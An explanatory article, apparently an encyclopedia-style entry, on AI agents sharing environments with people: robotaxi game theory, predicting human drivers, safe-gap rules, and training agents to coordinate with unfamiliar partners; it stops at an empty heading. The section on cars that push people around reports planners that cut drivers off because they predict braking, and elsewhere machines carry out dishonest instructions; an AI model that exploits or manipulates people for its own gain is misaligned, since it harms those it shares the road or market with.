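# AI agents sharing an environment with humans and other AI agents

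## What a mixed population of people and AI agents is

A mixed population is a group in which people and AI agents act in the same environment and affect one another. Examples include city traffic with robotaxis and a stock exchange where trading programs trade with human investors. Computer scientists, economists, traffic engineers and sociologists study such groups. They ask how an AI agent should act around both people and other machines, and what happens to the group once its members have adjusted to one another.

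A robotaxi, which is a driverless taxi controlled by software, pulls up to the south side of a four-way stop in an American city, where every car stops at the line and then leaves in order of arrival. A human driver pulls up opposite, waiting to turn left across its path. A second robotaxi from the same company is stopped on the east side, and a pedestrian has one foot on the crossing in front of the first robotaxi.

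Suppose the first robotaxi edges forward by half a metre. The human driver will probably take this as a claim to the next turn and hold back, whereas a car that stayed still might lose its turn. Edging forward is therefore right towards the driver, but it is wrong towards the pedestrian because it brings a bumper closer to someone who has already begun to cross. The second robotaxi runs the same software as the first. If each car's sensors record the other as having arrived slightly earlier, both cars will wait, edge forward, detect a moving car and brake, and they may then repeat the sequence.

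### Agents, policies and best responses

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driver, a pedestrian or a trading program. In an AI agent, software chooses the action. The boundary between human and AI agents can blur, as when remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, help its cars out of difficulties. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such occasions in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one for every 200 miles of driving.

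An agent's counterparts are the other agents, human or machine, whose actions affect its outcome. The robotaxi at the south line has three. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. A robotaxi's policy is a program that engineers can copy and edit, while a person's is an unwritten mix of habit, training and mood.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the best outcome, given what the others do. A situation is an equilibrium when every agent is playing a best response to the others. No agent can then gain by changing only its own action, although the outcome may still be poor.

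### The prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Two simple games capture much of what happens between an agent and a counterpart. In each, two players choose simultaneously, and each cell of the table gives your payoff first and the other player's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters for what follows, not their exact values.

In the prisoner's dilemma a player either cooperates or defects.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
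|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice, and the only equilibrium is for both players to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. Drivers face a similar choice when they enter a junction that they cannot clear before the light changes. Each driver gains a car's length whatever the rest do, but if they all do it, nobody moves. Two petrol stations that undercut each other until neither makes a profit are in the same position.

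Chicken takes its name from a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | Other yields | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| You go | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are the same four numbers with the two lowest swapped, and that is enough to change the character of the game. Now the best response depends on the counterpart: go if the other yields, yield if the other goes. There are two equilibria in which one player goes and the other gives way, and nothing in the table picks between them. Merging onto a motorway is a game of this sort. So is a meeting of two cars in a street with room for one, or of two firms that both think of opening in a town with custom for one. (At a real junction two cars that both wait lose time, so a payoff of 3 for mutual yielding is generous. Lowering it leaves every best response where it was.)

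Chicken also shows why an agent needs to forecast accurately what the other player will do. Let *q* be the probability that the other player goes. Going is then worth 5(1 − *q*) on average, and yielding is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *q*, so going is better whenever *q* is below two thirds. But a collision is much worse than zero. If the bottom right-hand cell is −100 instead, going is better only when *q* is below 2/103, or about 2 per cent. A robotaxi whose forecasts are wrong one time in twenty is then either dangerous or, if its engineers allow for the error, so cautious that it seldom goes.

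### How machines differ from people as counterparts

Cars in one fleet share a policy, so two of them in mirror-image situations take the same action. Human drivers differ in temper and eyesight, and those differences usually determine who goes first at a junction. In chicken, two identical cars either both yield (3, 3) or both go (0, 0), and they cannot reach either of the equilibria where one goes first. To do so, they need something that breaks the symmetry, such as a random delay, a radio link or a right-of-way rule that both apply to the same facts. In the prisoner's dilemma, sharing a policy helps, because neither player can get 5 by defecting alone and the engineer who writes the policy is choosing only between 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting.

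*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of people and machines together typically treat the artificial agents as independent of one another, though a company may own many of them and they may act in concert. For example, Hubbard recounts that Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed freeway driving at the end of July. That one decision changed the routes of a whole fleet, whereas human drivers are under no comparable central control.

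People also learn how machines behave and adjust to them. At a junction, two human drivers settle who goes first with a glance or a wave. A robotaxi has no driver to do either, and by Hubbard's figures 47.9 per cent of Waymo's California miles in that third quarter had no rider aboard either. The other driver therefore has to go by how such cars have behaved before. Every car in the fleet behaves alike, which makes this easier, since someone who meets fifty robotaxis in a month has in effect met the same counterpart fifty times. A driver who concludes that robotaxis always yield does best in the chicken table by not yielding, and some people do cut robotaxis off for this reason.

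In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of the research, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe a recurrent "machine penalty" in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, exploit it more readily and feel less guilt about doing so. In one of the experiments they discuss, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot. To separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from that of participants' beliefs about it, they told some participants the truth about which it was and misled others. The bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but lost that advantage once participants learned that they were bots.

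It is uncertain how far this finding applies on the road. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which one person faces one machine, the stakes are small and nobody can be hurt. Yasseri and colleagues also conclude that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. Still, the finding suggests that even if a machine copies the behaviour of a good human driver, people may not treat it as they would treat that driver.

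People and machines may also differ in which rules they follow. Many people roll through stop signs or drive slightly over the limit, and other drivers expect this. A company that programs its cars to do the same risks trouble with its regulator, so its cars may stop fully every time and lose turns at a busy four-way stop to people who don't. But a machine follows the rules its makers and users give it, so a pricing program may do things that a shopkeeper would consider wrong. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which delegating to a machine made dishonesty easier, because the machine carried out instructions that a human intermediary might have refused.

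### One agent and the whole population

Researchers who study mixed populations ask two questions that are easy to confuse: what a single agent should do, given the people and other agents around it, and what the population does once many agents act on the answer.

Distances between cars show how the answers can differ. An automated vehicle (AV) is one in which software controls the speed or all of the driving. The AV share, which traffic engineers call the penetration rate, is the fraction of vehicles that are AVs. Time headway is the time between the front bumpers of two successive vehicles passing the same point. At 108 kilometres an hour, a headway of 1.5 seconds corresponds to 45 metres. The number of vehicles a lane carries per hour is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds, so a lane of human drivers who keep a headway of 1.5 seconds can carry 2,400 an hour.

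Now give a few automated vehicles a more careful headway of 2.5 seconds. For the people inside them this is a sound choice, and while they are rare nobody else will notice. At an AV share of 20 per cent the average headway is 1.7 seconds and the lane carries about 2,120 vehicles an hour. At 100 per cent it carries 1,440. Every car is following a policy that looked right for one car, and the road has lost two fifths of its capacity. (This simple sum also assumes steady speeds. Real traffic breaks into stop-and-go waves, bands of slow cars that travel backwards along the road, and automated vehicles can make those better or worse.)

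In that example the human drivers carried on as before. If they react, adding cars that always yield can leave the collision rate unchanged. With the original numbers in the chicken table, drivers who meet at random and adjust until going and yielding give the same average payoff settle where two thirds of all moves are "go". Both cars then go, and collide, in four meetings out of nine. Suppose one car in five is replaced by a robotaxi that always yields and looks like any other car. Human drivers now meet more yielding, so going gives them a better payoff, and they go more often until two thirds of all moves are "go" again. Each human driver then goes five times out of six, and collisions still occur in four meetings out of nine.

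If the robotaxis are painted bright yellow, human drivers can recognise them and always go when they meet one. Among themselves, they drive as they did before the robotaxis arrived. Collisions fall from 44 per cent of meetings to about 28, since they now happen only between two human drivers. The robotaxis' average payoff drops from 1.67 to 1.4, while that of the human drivers rises from 1.67 to 2.33. Real drivers do not adjust so completely or so fast, so in a real city some of the benefit of unmarked safe cars would presumably survive, but an engineer who tested one such car in unchanged traffic would have predicted the full benefit.

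In other games, a few machines can change how the whole group behaves. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fraction of bots that acted partly at random helped a network of people to coordinate, and models in which a few agents that cooperate unconditionally are enough to sustain cooperation among the rest. They add that the second effect depends on how the others adapt, for instance on how strongly they favour whatever strategy has been most successful. Predicting what a mixed population will do therefore requires knowing the game and how people respond, as well as the AV share.

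### Traffic as the best-measured case

There is little evidence on whole populations outside traffic. Yasseri and colleagues note that much of the existing research looks at one person and one machine, and in many markets an outsider cannot tell which orders came from software. Traffic is easier to study because cameras, roadside detectors and satellite positioning record each vehicle's position and speed. The equations for one car following another are also short enough to analyse by hand, and researchers can simulate thousands of cars and then check the results with real ones on a track. California's Public Utilities Commission also collects figures on rides, miles and collisions from robotaxi operators, and counts any contact as a collision, however minor. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars had 201 collisions by that measure in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles.

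The term "automated vehicles" can refer to very different machines in different studies. The usual scale, from the engineering association SAE International, runs from 0 to 5. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1: it adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and the driver steers. Level 2 adds steering, with the driver still watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a person who can take over on request. Robotaxis are Level 4 and need no such person within the area and conditions their makers designed them for. Level 5 would remove that limit. A finding about Level 1 cars on a motorway may not apply to a Level 4 taxi at a crossing, or vice versa.

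Robotaxis are familiar in some cities but make up a tiny part of traffic overall. According to a Taiwanese market analysis, *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (DIGITIMES, 2026), companies had put nearly 6,000 of them on the road in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese cities by late October 2026. Waymo had about 4,000 and plans to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so fewer than one in 40,000 is a robotaxi. But Waymo has more than 900 cars in a Los Angeles service area of a little over 310 square kilometres, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026). That is about three per square kilometre, enough for people who regularly drive there to have an opinion of how robotaxis behave.

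## Predicting a counterpart that may be a person or a machine

A robotaxi in Los Angeles mostly meets people and occasionally another robotaxi. Software that handles both typically repeats a loop of five steps many times in a single encounter. It observes the other vehicle's position, speed and signals. It updates its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each type of counterpart. It predicts how the counterpart would respond to each action the robotaxi could take, and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. If the counterpart then does something unexpected, a simpler safety rule overrides the plan.

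### Updating a belief about the counterpart

In a hypothetical district, 20 per cent of cars are automated. At a stop sign, 70 per cent of automated cars and 20 per cent of human drivers wait longer than three seconds before moving off. Of every 100 cars that arrive, 14 of the 20 automated cars and 16 of the 80 human-driven cars wait that long. After one long wait, the probability that a car is automated therefore rises from 0.20 to 14/30, or 0.47. At the next junction, 70 per cent of those 14 automated cars and 20 per cent of those 16 human-driven cars would make another long wait. That leaves 9.8 automated cars and 3.2 human-driven cars, so a second long wait raises the probability to 0.75.

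This is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A long wait is 3.5 times as common among AVs as among people, so each one multiplies the odds that the counterpart is an AV by 3.5. A short wait multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and would have lowered the original probability of 0.20 to about 0.09.

The second update assumes that a person who waited a long time once is no more likely than anyone else to do so again. But people have habits, and if the 16 slow drivers are slow at every junction, all 16 wait again while only 9.8 of the AVs do, so the probability that the car is an AV falls to 0.38. The result also depends on the starting share of robotaxis. They are so rare on American roads overall that it takes nine long waits in a row before a car is more likely to be a robotaxi than to have a human driver.

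A camera can recognise most of today's robotaxis by the sensors on their roofs. When a vehicle has no visible signs of automation, its behaviour matters more as evidence. *SVBRD-LLM* (2025) presents a method that uses a language model to discover behavioural rules for identifying automated vehicles.

Knowing whether the counterpart is a person or a machine is useful only for predicting how it will respond. Suppose that when a robotaxi edges forward, an AV opposite goes anyway 5 per cent of the time and a person 40 per cent (invented numbers again). If the probability that the counterpart is an AV is 0.20, it goes 33 per cent of the time, and if the probability is 0.75, it goes 14 per cent of the time. In the game of chicken with a heavy penalty for a collision, going was worthwhile only if the chance of the counterpart going was below about 2 per cent. Evidence about the type can't bring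 the chance that low, because even a counterpart known to be an AV goes 5 per cent of the time. The robotaxi needs a less risky move than going, one that it can take back and that shows what this particular counterpart is about to do.

### Planning on the other driver's reaction

Planning software has traditionally predicted where each nearby car will go and then kept out of its way, as if the car were a moving obstacle. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, pointed out that this makes for defensive driving that other people find hard to read. It also leaves out the fact that the other driver will react. Their car solves the following problem:

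maximise *C*(*x*, *u*, *h*(*u*)) over *u*, where *h*(*u*) is the *h* that maximises *D*(*x*, *u*, *h*)

Here *x* is the current position and speed of both cars, *u* is the automated car's steering and acceleration over a short period ahead, and *h* is the driver's. *C* is the car's reward and *D* is the driver's. For each *u* it considers, the car works out the driver's best response and scores the two together.

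*D* is a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from the lane's centre and closeness to other cars. The researchers found the weights by recording people in a driving simulator and applying inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward under which the recorded behaviour scores well.

Suppose a self-driving car is about to change lanes and a driver is just behind it in the next lane. Merging behind that driver is worth 2 to the car. Merging ahead is worth 5 if the driver brakes and −50 if there is a crash. If the car's software assumes the driver will hold speed whatever happens, it predicts a crash from merging ahead, so it merges behind. Software that solves the problem above predicts that the driver will brake, since the driver also prefers braking to crashing, so it merges ahead.

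Some of the resulting behaviour looks like communication, though the researchers had not programmed any of it as signals. The car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. Their user study suggested that the car could influence real drivers in these ways as well as simulated ones. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, found the method more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote that the industry still commonly assumed that people act like moving obstacles.

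The method can fail when the driver isn't looking. In the invented merge, going ahead is the better choice only if the chance that the driver fails to brake is below about 5 per cent. A follow-up experiment in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) therefore gave the car a belief about whether the driver was attentive or distracted, and a reward for making that belief more certain. The experiment measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one type is certain and greatest when both are equally likely. At each step, the car's reward was the fall in entropy plus a weighted term for ordinary driving goals, such as not crashing. A reaction common to both types would not change the belief, so the car looked for actions that attentive and distracted drivers would react to differently. It nudged towards the next lane, braked in front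 of a following car, and crept into a junction.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 tested this in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to watch the road in some runs and play a game on a phone in others. The car that probed the drivers judged their state more accurately than one that only watched. When a driver turned out to be distracted, the probing car went back to its lane, braked less, or reversed to make room. Across both versions of the car, the average probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These averages differ in the correct direction, but they are far below the confidence needed for the merge.

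The experiment had other weaknesses, some of which Sadigh and colleagues list themselves. They modeled a distracted driver by manually reducing the weight that their ordinary driver model put on avoiding collisions. They assumed that a driver's type stays fixed, although a defensive driver might well turn aggressive after a car has tested their reactions. They also hadn't checked whether people would tolerate being tested this way.

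### Cars that push people around

If a car's software predicts that people will brake, it has an incentive to cut in front of them. It uses the other driver's reward only to predict what that driver will do, so it incurs no penalty for making the driver worse off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, one of the researchers behind the 2016 method, raised this objection in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They argued that selfish software had done little harm while it was cautious, but that game-theoretic cars had begun to cut people off and to inch forward at junctions to go first.

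The proposed remedy is to add a courtesy term to the car's own cost. This term is a weight times any increase in the driver's cost under the car's plan, compared with what that cost would have been in some alternative situation. In simulated lane changes, a larger weight made the car leave more room as it merged, and when the driver was going fast enough, the car merged behind instead. When turning left, the car waited for the oncoming driver to pass.

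Whether an automated car inconveniences a driver depends on the alternative used for comparison. Sun and colleagues simulate a driver turning right into the path of an automated car going straight. If the comparison is with a road without the car, or with a car that does all it can to help, then making the driver wait counts as an inconvenience and the car slows down. If the comparison is with the car carrying on as before, the driver would have had to wait anyway, and the car goes first. Choosing between these comparisons means deciding what drivers owe one another, which is hardly an engineering question. Adding courtesy to the model brought it closer to the recorded paths of drivers on American highways, so people seem to give courtesy some weight.

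Drivers can also learn to resist a car's influence. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, put 20 people in a simulator with an automated car programmed to slow them down on a highway and to cross ahead of them at a junction. Each person encountered each of three planners 30 times in each setting. Drivers at first gave way to a planner of the 2016 kind, but later found ways to avoid or ignore the car. Adding random noise to the car's actions did not preserve its influence. The third planner estimated both the driver's current strategy and how the car's behaviour was changing that strategy, and after 30 encounters the car was still crossing first. The participants could see a score that rewarded progress, 16 of them had played racing games, and nobody could be hurt, so they may have yielded less readily than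 commuters would.

This success is odd because the best planner on the highway was the one that held people back the most. In another experiment by the same group, 11 people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path. The drone did best when it switched at random between bold and timid crossings, because people then couldn't learn when it would give way. Drivers, however, expect automated cars to be aware of their intentions, act consistently with their expectations and behave in ways they can recognise, according to a list that *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws on. People can more easily take advantage of a car that meets those expectations.

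### Social value orientation

In the 2016 method drivers care only about their own reward. Yet people often brake to let someone turn, at a small cost to themselves. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, account for this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. They express it as an angle φ, and a driver then maximises

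cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

The table applies this to an oncoming driver who could brake for a car waiting to turn left. The numbers are invented. Braking lowers the driver's payoff by 1 and raises the waiting car's payoff by 3.

| Orientation | Angle | Value of braking to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −2.8 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −1.0 |
| Prosocial | 45° | +1.4 |
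| Altruistic | 90° | +3.0 |

With these payoffs, any driver whose angle is above about 18° brakes. An automated car that can estimate the angle can therefore predict which oncoming driver it can turn in front of. In one of the group's simulations, the car lets two egoistic drivers pass and turns when a third, altruistic driver slows down.

To estimate the angle, the software computes the path a driver with each candidate angle would take, and gives a higher likelihood to the angles whose paths are closer to what the driver has done. For example, if a prosocial driver would be slowing by now, one who hasn't slowed is probably egoistic. This is the same kind of inference as with the waits at the stop sign, but with a continuous range of types instead of two. The method also drops the assumption that the car leads and the driver follows. It is often unclear who is leading at a merge, so Schwarting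 and colleagues look for an equilibrium among the vehicles' plans.

They tested the predictions on 92 merges from recordings of US Highway 101, measuring squared error in position relative to a baseline model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoists in a game reduced the error to 0.947 of the baseline. Giving each driver the single angle that best fitted the whole merge reduced it to 0.821, and re-estimating the angle during the merge reduced it to 0.753. They report this last result as a 25 per cent improvement. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions fell by about 13 per cent, which is useful but doesn't remove the need for a safety margin.

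It is less clear what the angle measures. Psychologists use it for a lasting preference, and in their studies roughly half of people are prosocial and two fifths individualistic. But in one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the target lane was egoistic at two seconds, prosocial at five, when the car dropped back, and egoistic again once the other car was in. The angle there seems to describe the driver's behaviour at that moment more than a lasting trait. Part of the gain may have come from having a number that the software can adjust to recent motion. The estimate is also poor until the two cars are close enough to affect each other, which leaves little time to use it. The recordings also cover only people dealing with other people. If people are less considerate towards machines, as some laboratory experiments suggest, an automated car that relies on angles from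 human traffic will overestimate how courteous people will be towards it.

### A worst-case rule for when the prediction fails

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates how much testing a company would need before it could rely on its predictions. The paper, written at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, suggests that society would want at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. A company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate that level of safety, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

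They proposed a rule instead, called responsibility-sensitive safety. For one car following another, the least safe gap between them is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

where *v* is the follower's speed and *w* the leader's, *ρ* is the follower's reaction time, *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time, *b* is the least it will brake afterwards, and *B* is the hardest the leader might brake. (If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.)

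In this example, both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). The follower has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The leader brakes at 8 m/s² at most, which stops it in 25 metres. If the follower is accelerating at its maximum when the leader brakes, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres a second before it reacts, then needs up to another 55.1 metres to stop. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of about 40 metres, or 2 seconds of travel at 20 metres a second.

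Small changes in the assumptions move this figure a long way.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Follower reacts instantly | 25 m |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22 m |
| Leader never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 15 m |
| Leader can stop dead | 65 m |

A follower obeys the rule if, whenever the gap becomes too short, it reacts within *ρ* and then brakes at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that such a car never runs into the one ahead, as long as the leader doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for cars in a line. The rule doesn't depend on who or what is driving the other car. It guarantees that the car won't cause a crash, but not that it won't be in one, since a car with others on all sides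 can't stop them from hitting it.

### What caution costs

Counting 4.6 metres for the car itself, a gap of 40 metres gives a time headway of about 2.25 seconds, and a lane of such cars carries 1,600 vehicles an hour. The human drivers in the earlier example, with a headway of 1.5 seconds, carry 2,400. At 20 metres a second they leave about 25 metres between bumpers. (Real following distances vary a good deal, and a later section gives measurements.)

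Such drivers see a gap of 40 metres as room to move into. If someone moves into the middle of it, the automated car is 18 metres from its new leader, and by the rule it must brake at 4 m/s² for about a second, which slows it to 58 kilometres an hour. The car loses little more than a second each time, so twenty such intrusions delay its passengers by less than half a minute. But the driver behind has to react to the sudden braking and may see no reason for it. In a tally of Californian crashes from 2018 that Schwarting and colleagues cite, human drivers had run into the back of the automated car in 57 per cent of cases, many of them because the car did something they didn't expect.

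Merging is even harder, because an automated car that must leave 40 metres at each end needs 85 metres of clear road to fit between two cars, in traffic that leaves only 25. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this danger, and they reject the idea that a car should change lanes only where nobody else has to adjust, which they consider over-cautious. They wanted regulators to set the numbers in the formula, because each one involves a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. The car can also use prediction without making anyone's safety depend on it. It can edge towards the lane line, watch whether the driver behind drops back, and cross only once the gap is there. If the driver speeds up instead, the car stays in its lane and loses a few seconds.

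### Interactive prediction since 2025

Recent research tries to bring prediction and planning closer together. A car that predicts the traffic and then plans its own path makes its prediction before it knows what it will do itself. *Driving is a Game* (2025) argues that no earlier work had combined the best predictors and planners in one game-theoretic framework. It combines them through iterative best response, in which the software revises each vehicle's plan in turn against the latest plans of the others, using probabilities for what each vehicle intends. The 2026 real-time framework searches directly for a generalised equilibrium, in which the actions open to each vehicle depend on what the others do, because two cars can't occupy the same stretch of road at once.

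All these methods need a model of what each counterpart wants and how it reacts, but nobody has settled which model to use. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) examines which games vehicles on real roads are playing. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fit a standard car-following model to recorded trajectories and let its parameters vary with the surrounding traffic and with whether the follower and the leader are human or automated. They note that studies that assumed different behaviour have reached different conclusions about how stable mixed traffic is and how much of it a road can carry.

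Researchers also disagree on how to judge the results. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) argues that those who propose new controllers mostly report how well the automated car did, even though the encounter also involves a human driver. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) studies how people respond to a car that reciprocates, built using data from human drivers at junctions where it was unclear who should yield. The paper reports finding no earlier controlled study of the question.

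### Should automated vehicles identify themselves to one another?

A planner that counts on the other driver's reaction can fail badly when the other driver is a copy of itself. If two cars both use the 2016 method, each takes the role of leader, computes that the other's best response is to brake, and goes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) avoids this by having each automated car plan for its influence on one human driver and treat the actions of other automated cars as fixed. This is usually enough while automated cars are rare, but it doesn't help when two of them want the same gap.

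A radio message would help, and it could also let cars follow more closely. If the car ahead is automated and has committed to never braking harder than 4 m/s², the safe distance falls from 40 metres to 15. In *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning* (2025), simulated automated cars have a system that identifies the vehicles around them, so each car knows when it is behind a connected vehicle and can form a closely spaced platoon with it. A car behind an ordinary vehicle can still coordinate with a connected one further away.

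Another advantage of radio is that human drivers can't hear it. Machines can use it to coordinate with each other without revealing to people that they are cautious, as the yellow paint does in the chicken example. But this also means radio can't help machines coordinate with people waiting at the same junction. *ROBOPOL* (2025) points out that automated vehicles can send messages only to each other, while a police officer directing traffic can communicate only with people. It proposes a robot that does both, using gestures for people and radio for cars.

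Broadcasting only that a car is "automated" gives other cars little information, however, because cars from two companies may run quite different policies. The message also needs to include what the car is about to do and how hard it may brake. It has to be genuine, or a driver could buy a transmitter that makes other cars give way. Inferring from behaviour that a car is automated is no substitute for such a message here. If a car closes the gap to 15 metres because its leader is automated with a probability of 0.75, there is a one-in-four chance that the leader is driven by a person, who has made no commitment about braking.

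## Training agents for partners they have not met

The planners above use a model of the other driver and compute a response to it. Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce a policy without such a model. An agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy to earn more. The agent still needs a partner to train with, and the simplest choice is a copy of itself, an approach called self-play. The partner improves as the agent does, and nobody has to collect human data.

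Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess and Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success might not carry over to cooperation. In a contest, an agent can choose the move with the best guaranteed result, and an opponent's mistake only helps it. In the paper's competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. When both players share one payoff, the agent chooses the move that is best if its partner also plays perfectly. In the cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

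### The lever game

Two players can also fail when neither makes a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. If they pull the same one, both receive a reward of 1.0 for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and earns 1.0 every time. An agent trained in another laboratory might settle on the seventh. Nothing in the game favours any of the nine over the others, so the two agents have a one in nine chance of having picked the same lever, and together they earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the odd lever, but agents never learn to do this in self-play, because an agent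 and its copy can always earn 0.1 more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

When two agents trained together both pull the fourth lever, they are following a convention that works only because they share it, and another choice would have worked equally well. More training together doesn't prepare them for a new partner, since each agent is already playing a best response to the only partner it has ever had. Zero-shot coordination is cooperation with a stranger without practicing together first. Researchers often estimate it by cross-play, the score that agents from separate training runs get when paired.

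### Cooking with copies and with people

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, the cooks have to circle a central counter, which goes well only if both move in the same direction. In another, a wall of counters separates them, so one passes ingredients across and the other cooks and serves.

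Self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. They did much worse when paired with a program that imitated human play, and struggled to do even as well as a second imitation program did in their place. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other.

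To remedy this, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a neural network to copy the players, and used that network as the agent's training partner. In most kitchens they had to begin with self-play and gradually switch to the network, because an agent that started with a competent partner let the partner do the work.

They then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. One likely reason is that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. The analysis left out 41 games, many of them with participants who mostly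 got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Agents can realistically expect to meet people who test their limits, so the weaker result may better predict how they would perform outside experiments.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Other-play, the method Hu and colleagues proposed, needs no human data. An engineer first lists the game's symmetries, the ways to relabel it without changing the play or the payoffs. In the lever game, the nine better levers are interchangeable. Before each training round, the program shuffles the labels separately for each player, so one player's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. Training otherwise works as in self-play.

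Suppose an agent goes for one of the better levers with probability *p* and pulls the odd one otherwise. After the shuffle, two players who both go for a better lever match one time in nine, so the average payoff is

*p*²/9 + 0.9(1 − *p*)²

This is 0.11 when *p* is 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 when *p* is 0. The agent therefore learns to pull the odd lever, as will any other agent trained this way.

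Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and try to play the cards of each colour in order, for up to 25 points. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves, but 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents. In one such pairing, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second". Because the five colours are interchangeable, other-play shuffled them during training. Agents trained this way still averaged 23.93 with copies, and scored 15.32 in cross-play. Also training them to judge which of their own cards they could safely play raised the cross-play score to 22.07.

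Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best other-play bot, averaging 15.75, and one with a strong self-play bot, averaging 9.15. The researchers had chosen that self-play bot because it scored well with separately trained bots of the same kind, with a cross-play score of 20.99. A bot that scores well with separately trained bots can therefore still score poorly with people.

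Hu and colleagues also argued that if independent designers all had to adopt the same training method, other-play would serve them at least as well as any other. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) called their proof informal and set out the problem more rigorously. The bigger difficulty in practice is that other-play needs a list of the environment's symmetries, which is short for a card game but unknown for a city street. Agents trained with other-play can also still develop some private codes. One used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

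### Varying the partners

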